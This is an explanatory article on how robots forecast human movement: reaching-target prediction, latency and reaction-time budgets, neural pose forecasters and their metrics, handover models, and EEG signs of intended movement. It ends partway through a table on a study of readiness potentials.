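# Can a robot learn to anticipate people well enough to act before they do?

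## What does it mean for a robot to act before a person does?

Human motion prediction is the part of robotics and machine learning that estimates what a person will do next from what they have done so far. Engineers want it for machines that share space with people, such as an arm on an assembly line or a car approaching a crossing. For example, a worker may reach across a table for a metal part while a robot arm on the other side is already moving towards it. If the arm carries on, it may hit the worker's hand. If it stops whenever a hand comes near, nobody gets hurt but the work is very slow. The question is whether a model can predict where the hand is going early enough, and correctly often enough, for the arm to go elsewhere or get to the part first while the worker is still reaching.

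Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah (2015), in *Fast Target Prediction of Human Reaching Motion for Cooperative Human-Robot Manipulation Tasks*, tested almost exactly this scene with a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Cameras tracked the person's arm 120 times a second. The robot started towards a fixed halfway position, and 416.6 milliseconds (ms) into the person's reach, the software predicted the person's target and sent the robot to a different one. Over 20 trials of each layout, the software predicted correctly 80% of the time when the targets lay in a row and 70% when they formed a grid. With so few trials, the result for the row is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The example reaches also came from the same person who then did the task, so the results don't show how well the method works with someone new.

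### Beating the movement and beating the response

A machine can act before a person in two senses. It can finish before the person completes their own action, such as when a robot arm takes a part, or clears the space above it, while the person's hand is still on its way. It can also act too fast for the person to respond to it, whatever they were doing beforehand. The second sense doesn't require a model of the person, just as a mousetrap can catch a mouse using only a spring.

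Safety researchers have studied the speed problem for decades. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) related the risk of injury to the robot's speed and to human reaction time, the delay between an event and the start of a person's response. The model divided that delay into perceiving, deciding and moving, and perceiving alone typically took 50 to 200 ms. Hattori, Yamada and colleagues (2012) timed how long seated volunteers took to start moving their heads away when a robot's sharp tip suddenly advanced towards their eyes. Neither study required the robot to predict anything.

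People reading the evidence can easily mistake a demonstration of speed for one of foresight. A robot may move before anyone can respond without predicting what the person was about to do, and a robot that predicts very well may have motors too slow to act on its predictions in time.

### Faster reactions, early signs and habits

Engineers have three ways to make a robot act before a person does. The most direct is to have the robot wait for the event, as a person would, and cut its latency, the delay from sensing to the start of movement. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the latency of the company's table-tennis robot at 20.2 ms, compared with roughly 230 ms for elite human players.

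Another way is to read the early signs of a person's movement, since muscles become active before a limb visibly moves and the shoulder turns before the hand nears its target. *Fast human motion prediction for human-robot collaboration with wearable interfaces* (2019) combined wearable motion sensors with electrodes that pick up muscle activity, inferred the target during the reach, and sent an industrial arm to the matching place in its own workspace. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah used the opening part of the movement itself, without electrodes.

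A robot can forecast from habit or context before a person moves. If the assembly instructions put the bolt after the bracket, a model can expect the bolt before the worker's arm moves. This gives the robot more lead time, meaning how long before an action a correct forecast of it is available. But a poor expectation can outweigh good evidence from the arm. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah measured this effect by adding simulated expectations of varying quality to their recorded reaches. The task had twelve possible reaches, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Expectations that were right 10% or 20% of the time made the combined forecast worse than one based on arm movement alone, while expectations that were right more than 30% of the time improved it.

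The gain was largest at the start of the reach and in a layout of nine targets where the paths of the hand often overlapped. In that layout, expectations that were right more than 70% of the time improved initial performance by about 144%, compared with about 29% when the targets lay in a row. This makes sense because context adds most when the movement is ambiguous. But the accuracy of the expectations was simulated, and someone would still have to build a model of the task that achieves it.

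### What examples add to rules

A programmer could write rules for all of this by hand. The simplest rule for a reach is to extend the hand's recent path in a straight line and see which part it meets. *Anticipating many futures* (2017) compared that rule with a model trained on human movement, using ten reaches to each of four targets 25 to 30 cm apart. A classifier that used only the hand's recent positions reached 99.9% accuracy only when the hand was at the target, around 1,300 ms into the reach. Extending the path allows somewhat earlier prediction, but accurate prediction after about 300 ms required the trained model.

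Learning replaces the rule with a record of how people moved. In Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah's method, the record for each target holds the arm's average position at each instant and how much that position varied between examples. As a new reach unfolds, the software aligns it in time with each record, scores the match, and picks the target with the best score. Nobody has to write down what distinguishes a reach to the third bin from a reach to the fourth, and a wobble that is normal for one target lowers that target's score only slightly.

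*Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016) assumes that a person's movement minimises some unknown cost. The method estimates that cost from examples, then repeatedly plans the rest of the reach from the person's current posture, taking account of the partner moving nearby. The paper claims that single-arm reaches are predictable in known tasks, but that predicting movement is very challenging in tasks nobody has specified beforehand, so the examples have to resemble the task.

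### Recognising, anticipating and acting

Researchers use "prediction" loosely, so it helps to sort the work by how much of the action the camera has already seen. *About Time* (Stergiou and Poppe, 2024), a survey of more than 1,200 papers on understanding actions in video, uses "recognition" when the whole action is visible, "prediction" when the action is partly complete, and "forecasting" when it has not begun. Recognising a reach after the fingers have closed on the part is fine for keeping a log of the work, but too late for a robot arm that should already have moved.

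For the arm, the useful prediction happens earlier and takes two forms. Intent recognition infers a person's goal or action before they complete it, as in the PR2 experiment. Motion forecasting predicts the future positions of the body or its joints. In *Unsupervised Early Prediction of Human Reaching for Human-robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces*, Luo, Hayne and Berenson forecast the rest of a reach from the part already observed, so that the robot can steer around it. The prediction horizon is how far ahead such a model predicts.

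Neither of these makes the robot move, and acting on a forecast requires a separate choice about what the robot should do. *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) tested three behaviours for one wheeled robot with 30 volunteers, each of whom walked to one of four goals to hand over an object. In the reactive behaviour, the robot drove towards where the person was. In the anticipatory behaviour, it drove towards where a model predicted the person would be up to 2.5 seconds later. In the proactive behaviour, it used the same forecast but leaned towards the goal nearest to itself, to hint that the person should go there instead.

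The hint often worked. In 54% of the trials to the two goals nearest the robot, the volunteer first headed for a different goal and then switched to the robot's goal. So the robot's action changed the behavior that the model had forecast, which makes it hard to judge whether the forecast was right.

A robot also needs an estimate of how reliable its forecast is. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, argue that the intent estimator must pass calibrated uncertainty to the controller. Probabilities are calibrated when events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. A controller that receives only the label "left bin" can either go or stay. If it also receives a calibrated probability of 55%, it can move to a position that suits either bin and wait for more evidence, much as the PR2 did with its halfway stop.

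### The time budget

A forecast is useful only if its lead time exceeds the time that the robot needs to sense, compute and move. Let $T$ be the moment when the person's action is complete, $t_f$ the moment when a correct forecast becomes available, $L$ the robot's latency and $M$ the time that its own movement takes. The robot gets there first when

$$T - t_f > L + M$$

Suppose a reach lasts 500 ms and its target is recognisable after 200 ms, which leaves a lead time of 300 ms. The robot has a latency of 20 ms and takes 300 ms to move, so it arrives 20 ms late. If the forecast comes 100 ms earlier, the lead time grows to 400 ms and the robot arrives 80 ms early.

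| Forecast ready | Latency | Robot's movement | Robot arrives | Compared with the hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 ms | 20 ms | 300 ms | 520 ms | 20 ms late |
| 100 ms | 20 ms | 300 ms | 420 ms | 80 ms early |
| 200 ms | 0 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms | level |
| 200 ms | 230 ms | 300 ms | 730 ms | 230 ms late |

The row with zero latency is the interesting one. Perfect electronics would only earn this robot a tie, because nearly all of its budget goes on moving the arm. Cutting latency from 230 ms to 20 ms is a big gain, and after that the remaining options are a faster arm or an earlier forecast. (An easier action also helps. Stopping short usually takes less time than travelling to the part.)

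An earlier forecast tends to be less accurate because the method has seen less of the movement. In Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah's offline tests with the targets in a row, the method predicted the right target for 73% of reaches after 20% of the movement, 90% after 43% and 98% after 80%. In a 500 ms reach, 20% of the movement is 100 ms and 40% is 200 ms. If those proportions carried over, a robot that forecast at 100 ms and beat the person by 80 ms would head for the wrong place about one time in four. A robot that forecast at 200 ms and finished 20 ms behind the person would do so about one time in ten. The proportions may not carry over, since the recorded reaches seem to have lasted well over a second and a quicker reach gives the cameras fewer frames.

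### How fast people respond

To act before a person responds, a robot has to beat human reaction time, which depends heavily on what the person has to do. In the fastest standard test, people press a button as soon as anything appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 this way and found a mean of 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting screen and mouse delays. Age made little difference, about half a millisecond per year.

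Choosing between responses takes much longer. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, asked 1,466 adults from the same community in New Zealand to press one button for a blue P and another for letters that differed in colour, shape or both. Response times averaged 550 ms and rose by 2.8 ms per year of age, from 472 ms in the youngest group to 590 ms in the oldest. Easier choices are quicker. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, people pressed the left or right key to match an arrow, and young adults averaged 365 ms and older adults 414 ms. That test allowed only 500 ms per answer, though, which cut off slow responses and probably lowered both averages.

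The arm in the example takes 300 ms to move. A person who only has to notice it and flinch would start to respond 70 to 90 ms before it arrives, but a person who needs 550 ms to work out which way to go would not decide until 250 ms after it arrives. These reaction times come from laboratory tests of people who were waiting for a signal with a finger on a button, so a worker thinking about something else is likely to be slower.

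People respond faster when a movement is already under way. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of what robots can borrow from the brain, a hand begins to correct its path 100 to 150 ms after its target moves, and it can do so without the person noticing that the target moved. So if a robot pulls a part away while someone is reaching for it, the person will respond sooner than the button tests suggest. These corrections also limit forecasts, because a target that was correct at 200 ms can be out of date before the hand lands.

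### How good is good enough

No single accuracy lets a robot act before people do "well enough", because the accuracy it needs depends on the lead time and on how serious a mistake would be. The PR2, working with four bins in a row, forecast the person's bin correctly 80% of the time, and its job was to reach for a different one. If it picks at random among the other three bins, it meets the person's hand only when the forecast is wrong and the pick happens to be the person's true target, which is one third of 20%, or about 7% of the time. Without a forecast, a random pick among the four bins would meet the hand 25% of the time. So a fairly mediocre forecast removes most of the conflicts.

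Suppose the same robot instead has to meet the worker's hand, for example to pass a tool at the right bin. Every wrong forecast is then a failure, so the failure rate is 20% with the same model. If the forecast arrives too late for the arm to get there, the failure rate is 100% however accurate the model is.

The consequences of each failure vary even more than the rate. A false alarm, meaning a forecast of an action the person was not going to take, sends the PR2 on a short detour to another bin. A car that brakes hard on a fast road for a pedestrian who was never going to step out may be hit from behind. How sure a robot should be before it acts therefore depends on how bad a wrong move would be compared with waiting. Waiting does little harm at a sorting table but can be fatal at a crossing.

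## How does a machine learn to forecast human movement?

A motion forecaster learns from recordings of people moving. Software turns each instant of a recording into a list of joint positions, and a model learns to predict the lists that follow. Most current forecasters are neural networks that output future poses of the whole body. They use a single set of adjustable numbers (parameters) for all the movements in the training data, unlike the PR2's software, which has a separate record for each target.

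### From camera to forecast

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for a robot that works beside one person. A neural network marks the person's joints (left elbow, right wrist and so on) in images from two cameras and estimates how uncertain each mark is. Because the software knows where both cameras are, it can triangulate each joint's position in three dimensions. It adds the resulting pose to a short buffer of recent poses. A second network, a transformer, uses the whole buffer to predict the next few poses, with an uncertainty for each joint. This cycle repeats with each new pair of images. The pipeline turns the uncertainties into regions around the joints by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the size of each region. The robot carries out a planned movement only if the movement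 stays clear of these regions.

When a monitor flags an image as too unlike the training data, the software instead uses the pose it forecast a moment earlier. Thumm and colleagues found that this fallback cut interruptions to the robot's work by 24%.

The network is trained beforehand. A one-minute recording at 25 frames per second contains 1,500 poses. Guo, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Back to MLP*, use windows of 60 poses, with the first 50 (two seconds) as the input and the last 10 (0.4 seconds) as the target. Sliding the window along one frame at a time gives 1,441 examples from that recording. None need labeling, because the recording already contains the answer. The network predicts the target, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Guo and colleagues repeat this 35,000 times, which takes about half an hour on one graphics card.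 To forecast a full second, they feed the network's output back in as input and run it again.

Other studies use different numbers of input and forecast frames. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Motion Prediction via Continual Prior Compensation*, mostly use 10 frames to forecast 25. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses 6 frames to forecast 60, or two seconds.

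When the network runs on a robot, every step after filming delays the robot's response. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) reports 11.6 ms per frame for KNOWN, a network that estimates a three-dimensional body from one image. Forecasting can take much longer. In *Long-Term Prediction of Local and Global Human Motion with Occlusion Recovery* (2026), a single forecast took about 250 ms on graphics processors that were several years old. For a robot with 300 ms of lead time, that would leave about 50 ms for everything else, including moving the arm.

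### What the recordings contain

Most of the published numbers come from Human3.6M, a dataset of 3.6 million poses recorded with motion capture, which tracks the body far more precisely than ordinary video does. Seven actors perform 15 scenarios, such as eating, greeting, talking on the phone and walking a dog, but none is an assembly task. Guo and colleagues follow the usual protocol of training on five actors, tuning on a sixth and testing on the seventh, so the main results on this dataset measure how well a model forecasts one person's movement.

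Researchers also remove the body's overall position and rotation before training, so the model learns only how the limbs move relative to the body. To predict where a person's hand will be in the room, a robot arm also needs a forecast of the whole body's path, and errors in that forecast add to the published errors.

Several other datasets are in common use. AMASS pools 24 motion-capture collections, from everyday movements to dancing. 3DPW contains people indoors and outdoors, and the usual selection from CMU-MoCap covers eight kinds of action. HA4M, in which people assemble a gear train, is the closest to the worker at the bench. For walking, the standard choice is the pair of datasets ETH and UCY, which together contain the paths of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Each pedestrian is a single point moving over the ground. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian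 Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) used these datasets to compare forecasters.

### What each kind of model does with the past

A recurrent network reads one pose at a time, updating a running summary as it goes. After the last observed pose, it predicts the next one, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats. A one-second forecast at 25 frames per second takes 25 such steps, and any error in an early step feeds into all the later ones. Martinez, Black and Romero (2017), in *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks*, reduced this problem by feeding the network its own predictions during training, so that it learned to continue from imperfect poses.

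Transformers look at the whole window together. A calculation called attention gives each part of the past a weight for its relevance to the present. In one design that Guo and colleagues describe, the network cuts the past into short stretches, finds the ones that resemble what the person is doing now, and builds the forecast from a weighted sum of them. This suits repetitive movement. If someone has already raised a cup to their mouth and put it down, the network can reuse that when the hand closes on the cup again. (A graph network does something similar across the body, letting the forecast for one joint draw on the others.)

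siMLPe, the model in *Back to MLP*, is a plain feed-forward network, meaning that numbers go in at one end, pass through a fixed series of layers and come out at the other. Its input is a table with a row for each of the 50 frames and a column for each of 66 coordinates (22 joints in three dimensions). A standard transform first rewrites each column as a sum of slow and fast waves. One layer then mixes the columns, so that joints can inform each other. After that, 48 layers mix only the rows, so that different moments can inform each other, and a last layer mixes the columns again before the software turns the waves back into positions. The output is a displacement from the last observed pose rather than a pose from scratch.

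Apart from a normalisation step, siMLPe uses only multiplication and addition. It has 0.14 million parameters, while the networks that Guo and colleagues compared it with have 2.55 to 15.58 million, and it had the lowest error on Human3.6M at every horizon. The researchers also tested its two kinds of layer separately. With only the layers that mix moments in time, the error one second ahead was 110.5 mm, compared with 109.4 mm for the full model. With only the layers that mix joints, it was 131.9 mm, barely better than forecasting no movement. So on these recordings, the model predicts a joint's future mostly from that joint's own past.

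Zhang and Cui's PhysMoP model treats the body as a mechanical system. It estimates the body's inertia and the forces on it, then uses them to calculate the acceleration and the next pose. Another branch of the model forecasts from data alone, much as siMLPe does, and a small network sets how much weight each branch gets at each moment.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by the observed past, until a plausible future movement is left. Each run starts from different noise, so running the model 20 times gives 20 different forecasts. Tang and colleagues describe BeLFusion, which applies this process to a compressed version of the movement. It first learns to compress and rebuild movements, then learns to generate varied ones.

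### Left, right or the middle

The reason to want 20 forecasts is that a single forecast can be wrong in a systematic way. Suppose that people walk towards a pillar, half of them pass a metre to the left of its centre, half pass a metre to the right, and nothing in their earlier movement gives away which. Call the left path −1 and the right path +1, and let $f$ be the model's forecast. Its average squared error is

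$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2 = f^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $f = 0$, straight into the pillar. A model that always forecasts "left" is exactly right half of the time and scores 2, twice as bad as the model that is never right. Training on squared error therefore pushes the network towards a path that nobody takes. If 70% of people go left, the best forecast by this measure is −0.4, and nobody takes that path either.

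For a robot at a bench, this could mean avoiding the empty space between two bins and steering into the bin the worker is reaching for.

The way out is to let the model output several futures with weights, such as "left, 50%" and "right, 50%". The training score then has to change too. Instead of measuring distance, it measures how much probability the model gave to what the person did. A common form is a sum of bell curves,

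$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where each curve $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$, and training minimises $-\log p(x)$. With only one curve available, the best fit sits on the pillar with a spread of one metre. Two curves with a spread of 10 cm, one on each real path, give the person's true path about eight times as much probability density, so training now rewards the model for splitting its forecast. A diffusion model has no explicit weights, but a robot can estimate them by counting. If 14 of 20 samples go left, the weight on left is about 70%.

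Predicting several possible futures doesn't always reduce error. *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) compares the joint-angle error of a model that does this with that of five models that predict only one future. For smoking, 400 ms ahead, the new model's error was 0.40, against 0.76 to 1.46 for the others. For walking, 80 ms ahead, its error was 0.36, higher than the others' 0.15 to 0.28. A walking person's movement can vary very little over the next 80 ms, so predicting extra futures adds little.

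Tang and colleagues found that a network forecast the near future better when trained on that alone than when trained on the near and far future together. They argue that the far future varies so much that its errors dominate the training. They therefore train in stages, starting with the first 3 frames, then adding the next 9 and finally the last 13, and reduce the weight of the later frames whenever the network starts to lose what it learned about the earlier ones. For a model called PGBIG, this cut the error at 80 ms from 10.3 to 9.1 mm on Human3.6M and from 13.7 to 7.1 mm on 3DPW.

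### How researchers score a forecast

The usual score for body poses is the mean per-joint position error, or mean joint error. For $N$ joints with true positions $J_i$ and forecast positions $\hat{J}_i$,

$$\text{mean joint error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{J}_i - J_i \rVert$$

which is the average distance, in millimetres, between where the model put each joint and where it really was. Walking paths have two measures. Average displacement error is the mean distance between forecast and truth over all the future moments, and final displacement error is the distance at the last one. If a forecast is off by 10, 20 and 60 cm at three successive moments, its average displacement error is 30 cm and its final displacement error is 60 cm. Forecasters for cars use the same two measures.

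These scores don't expose the averaging problem. In the pillar example, the forecast through the middle is always off by one metre. A forecast that always goes left is off by zero half the time and by two metres the other half, which also averages one metre. The two models get the same score, though knowing about the two real paths would be much more useful to a robot.

It also matters whether a paper gives the error *at* one second or the average error *up to* one second. Guo and colleagues scored siMLPe both ways, following different groups' test procedures, and got 109.4 mm at one second and an average of 63.7 mm up to one second.

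Models that forecast several possible futures usually get a best-of-$k$ score. The model makes $k$ forecasts, often 20, and only the one closest to the person's actual path counts. At the pillar, a model that forecasts both "left" and "right" has a best-of-2 error of zero. But a robot that has to choose one side before the person reaches the pillar would choose wrongly half the time, and its forecast would then be off by two metres.

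Schöller and colleagues showed how easy this kind of improvement can be. They took a constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that a pedestrian keeps the speed and direction of their latest step, and added random turns, typically of up to 25 degrees. Scoring the best of 20 such forecasts cut the average displacement error from 0.39 to 0.28 m and the final displacement error from 0.83 to 0.56 m, although the random turns contain no information about the pedestrian. On the same score, this method beat both of the generative neural networks in the comparison, which had average errors of 0.32 and 0.54 m. Best-of-k is a reasonable check that a model's forecasts include what people really do, but it is a poor guide to how a robot will perform if it has to commit to one forecast, because the robot can't know in advance which one is most accurate.

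### When doing nothing beat the networks

Martinez and colleagues compared the best recurrent networks of the day with a simple baseline, which assumed the person would freeze in their last observed pose. The baseline was more accurate over short horizons, partly because the networks' first forecast pose jumped away from the last observed one. The team then rebuilt the network to predict the change from the current pose instead of a new pose, and trained it on all 15 activities in the dataset together. It produced the best short-term results up to then.

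The repair looks less effective in hindsight. The original study measured errors in joint angles, but when Guo and colleagues later listed the same network's errors in millimetres, the network was about as accurate as a frozen pose. At 80 ms the network's error was 25.0 mm and the frozen pose's was 23.8 mm, and at one second both were 136.6 mm.

Schöller and colleagues did much the same for walking. When forecasting the next 4.8 seconds of a path from the previous 3.2, constant velocity had a final displacement error of 0.83 m, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 m for the two best neural networks that gave a single forecast. They attribute this to the networks having learned about the places as well as the people. They trained each network on four scenes and tested it on the fifth. In the scene called Hotel, most people walk up and down the picture, whereas in the other four most walk across it.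 A simple feed-forward network trained on those four was off by 1.59 m on average at Hotel, compared with 0.27 m for constant velocity. They also found that removing the older part of a pedestrian's path did not make the networks less accurate, so most of that history was redundant.

Forecasts that assume constant velocity do badly where paths branch. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that learns where people tend to turn. The model's forecasts included the right end point 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. The comparison favours the learned model, which could forecast several end points while constant velocity gives only one, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

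Since then, networks have clearly outperformed the frozen-pose baseline at forecasting body movement, and comparing against it has become routine. *KOALA* (2026), for example, forecasts poses from how a body disturbs WiFi signals and compares the result with a frozen pose at each horizon. Some engineers still see no need for a network to forecast walking. The robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) forecasts people's movement using constant velocity on straight paths and constant turning on circular ones. That seems sensible for a robot that can revise its plan at each step a pedestrian takes.

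### Error against horizon

The table gives the mean joint error on Human3.6M, in millimetres, for the frozen pose and three models. The PhysMoP figures come from Zhang and Cui, and the frozen pose figures come from Guo and colleagues.

| Time ahead | Frozen pose | siMLPe (Guo and colleagues) | PGBIG trained in stages (Tang and colleagues) | PhysMoP (Zhang and Cui) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
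| 80 ms | 23.8 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| 160 ms | 44.4 | 21.7 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
| 320 ms | 76.1 | 46.3 | 45.5 | 28.4 |
| 400 ms | 88.2 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| 1,000 ms | 136.6 | 109.4 | 109.2 | 103.9 |

At 80 ms the networks remove 60% to 91% of the frozen pose's error, but at one second they remove only 20% to 24%. siMLPe and the staged training are four years apart, and their errors at one second differ by 0.2 mm. That slightly understates the progress, because siMLPe used two seconds of history and Tang and colleagues used 0.4 seconds. When they tested siMLPe in their own setup, its error at one second was 116.0 mm.

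Physics helps most when momentum determines the movement. PhysMoP's mechanical branch alone is as accurate as the full model up to 320 ms. At one second, its error is 148.2 mm, worse than assuming the person stays still, because errors accumulate from step to step. Over longer horizons, the person's choices matter more than their momentum, and the equations don't model those choices.

Average error also varies widely between activities. One second ahead, siMLPe is off by 55.7 mm for walking, 74.5 mm for eating, 142.4 mm for sitting down and 168.7 mm for posing. Walking is repetitive, whereas a person who is posing may do almost anything next. Errors at the hands are probably larger than these averages, because an error at the shoulder carries down the arm and adds to those at the elbow and wrist. If bins stand 25 to 30 cm apart, as the targets did in the reaching experiment of *Anticipating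 many futures*, an error of 11 cm or more at the hand uses up most of the margin between one bin and the next.

All the figures in the table assume that the model knows the person's past poses exactly, from motion capture, but a robot with a camera has to estimate them. Zhang and Cui report that KNOWN's estimated poses on Human3.6M are off by 55.9 mm on average, even after the estimated body is aligned with the true one, and by 70.3 mm on images unlike most of its training data. Such a robot can't forecast a pose 80 ms ahead with an error of only 2.1 mm, because its estimate of the current pose is already off by far more than that.

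Noise does particular damage to physics-based models, which need the body's acceleration. The simplest estimate takes three successive positions and computes

$$a = \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{\Delta t^2}$$

If each position has an independent error of 10 mm and the frames are 40 ms apart, the error in the acceleration is about 15 m/s², or 1.5 times the acceleration due to gravity. Real errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar, which makes the acceleration error smaller. Zhang and Cui propose smoothing the poses first and giving less weight to uncertain frames, but they haven't yet tested this. Thumm and colleagues instead give the forecaster the uncertainty of each past joint position as an extra input.

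*KOALA* shows how a rough starting pose affects a forecast. At 100 ms, the model was off by 52.1 mm, and simply keeping the starting pose frozen was off by 56.3 mm, so nearly all of the error was there before forecasting began. The model's advantage was larger at one second (65.7 mm against 91.9 mm) and at two seconds (61.9 mm against 78.9 mm).

Fewer published figures cover forecasts beyond two seconds, and those for walking measure errors in a person's position on the ground, not in the pose of their body. On the ETH and UCY paths, predicting that people would keep a constant velocity gave a final displacement error after 4.8 seconds that ranged from 0.51 m at Hotel to 1.15 m in a university scene. A robot could use such forecasts to keep well clear of someone in a corridor, but not to meet their hand.

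### Handing an object to a robot

For a handover, a robot needs to forecast a person's movement a couple of seconds ahead and predict the position of the hand accurately. Gómez-Izquierdo, Laplaza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Context-Aware Human Motion Prediction for Efficient Robot Handovers*, adapted siMLPe to this task as IntentMotion. In their recordings, ten volunteers each carried a 10 cm cylinder towards a humanlike robot called IVO from six metres away, sometimes around obstacles. The volunteers acted naturally, made gestures or behaved adversarially, and the researchers grouped these behaviours into two intents, collaboration and no collaboration. The model takes 50 frames of nine points on the upper body as input and forecasts one second at a time, out to 2.5 seconds.

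IntentMotion differs from siMLPe in two ways. It turns the intent label into a list of learned numbers and adds them to the movement data after the first layer, so the same past movement can produce different forecasts. It also adds training penalties for the right hand, because plain siMLPe tended to forecast a hand that stayed still. Squared error would favour that forecast when the hand might move in several directions. One penalty covers the hand's position and another its speed. In collaborative recordings, a third pulls the forecast hand towards the robot's gripper.

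An earlier handover model by Laplaza and colleagues was off by 0.355 m on average across the upper body and took 3,680.6 ms per forecast. IntentMotion was off by 0.165 m and took 18.5 ms, with about 2% of the parameters. The gain in speed probably matters more than the gain in accuracy. The older model's forecasts covered only 2.5 seconds, so they were out of date before the robot received them and could not have guided a live handover on that hardware.

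The intent label contributed little to either gain. Plain siMLPe, without the label, already had an error of only 0.177 m. Tuning its settings reduced that to 0.171 m, adding the label to 0.168 m, and adding the hand penalties to 0.165 m. The label helped more with the right hand, cutting its error from 0.215 to 0.200 m, and the penalties brought it down to 0.195 m. The older, slower model still forecast the hand better, with an error of 0.151 m. The hand is the one joint that has to meet the gripper, and the fast model's average error there is nearly twice the size of the cylinder.

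Those figures for intent also depend on somebody supplying the true label. In use, the robot would have to infer it, and Gómez-Izquierdo and colleagues' classifier for doing so was right 81.1% of the time on volunteers it had not seen in training. Collaborative examples outnumbered the others, so a classifier could score well on accuracy by favouring "collaboration". The macro F1 score, which counts both classes equally and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.654 for their classifier, which suggests that it often misjudged the people who weren't going to cooperate.

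When the researchers labelled a recorded approach "collaboration", the model forecast that the person would bring a raised hand to the robot, but when they labelled the same approach "no collaboration", it forecast that the person would stop sooner and keep the hand low. A robot that wrongly infers collaboration will therefore expect a handover from someone who does not intend one.

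## How early does a person's next move show?

A robot can forecast an action only after its sensors pick up some sign of it. In the handover recordings, the signs were the volunteer's walk and hand position, which both come fairly late. Brain activity changes a second or more before a movement, and people often look at an object and then tense their arm muscles before reaching for it. An electrode cap may show only that a worker will move within half a second, while their gaze may show only which bin they will reach for.

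### Brain activity before a movement

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke used it to find the readiness potential, a slow change of a few microvolts that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet later asked people to move a wrist whenever they liked and to note on a clock when they decided to. As Lavazza (2016) recounts in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the potential began about 550 ms before unplanned movements, and people reported deciding about 350 ms after it began. It seemed that a machine reading the EEG could detect the decision before the person was aware of it.

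When a decision appears to happen depends on how researchers time it. *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) reports that the clock method puts the intention about 0.15 seconds before the movement, while a method that interrupts people with a sound at a random moment puts it about 1.5 seconds before. In the second method, people cancel the movement if they already intended it when they hear the sound. The difference doesn't affect a robot's lead time, which is counted back from the movement, not from the person's awareness.

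The earliest forecasts need the most intrusive equipment. Lavazza describes brain scans that predicted, with better-than-chance accuracy, whether people would move the left or the right finger a few seconds before they were aware of choosing, but the people had to lie in a scanner. Another team recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 people. The activity of 256 of them was enough to predict an impending decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 ms before the person reported making it.

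The brain signal that precedes a single movement is much harder to detect with an EEG cap than with implants. In *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals* (Lew, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2012), eight healthy volunteers rested a hand on a button, heard which of four targets to reach for, waited at least two seconds, and then reached whenever they liked. Software classed each 500 ms stretch of EEG as rest or preparation. On average, it detected the coming reach more often than chance from 460 ms before the hand left the button, and its hit rate peaked at 76%, 167 ms before. The researchers tried to predict only when a person would move, not which target they would reach for.

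The usable lead time is probably shorter than 460 ms. Lew and colleagues cleaned the EEG with a non-causal filter, which computes each value partly from later samples. Some of the voltage change from the movement could therefore have leaked into the period before it, and a robot working live has no later samples to use.

It's also unclear how far these results extend beyond the laboratory. The movements in Libet's experiments were arbitrary, and it didn't matter when people made them. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites more recent experiments that seem to show no readiness potential before deliberate choices. A worker who picks up a bolt because the bracket is ready may be making a deliberate choice.

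### A duel between ten people and a computer

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested the readiness potential in real time with a game in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*. Schultze-Kraft (2016) gives the fullest account in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*. Ten people each sat with a foot near a floor button and watched a circle on a screen. Once the circle turned green, they had to wait two seconds and could then press at any time unless it turned red. They earned a bonus for pressing before the circle turned red and for waiting longer before pressing.

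In the first stage, the red light came on at random, between 2 and 18.5 seconds after the green. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each person's EEG to distinguish the last 1.2 seconds before the calf muscle became active from 1.2 seconds of rest before the green light. In the second stage, the classifier processed the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG every 10 ms and turned the light red when its output crossed a threshold. The participants didn't know anything had changed. Before the third stage, the researchers told them that the computer was predicting when they would move, and asked them to be unpredictable.

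| How the trial ended | Random red light | Computer reading EEG | Same, participants told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move, then stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
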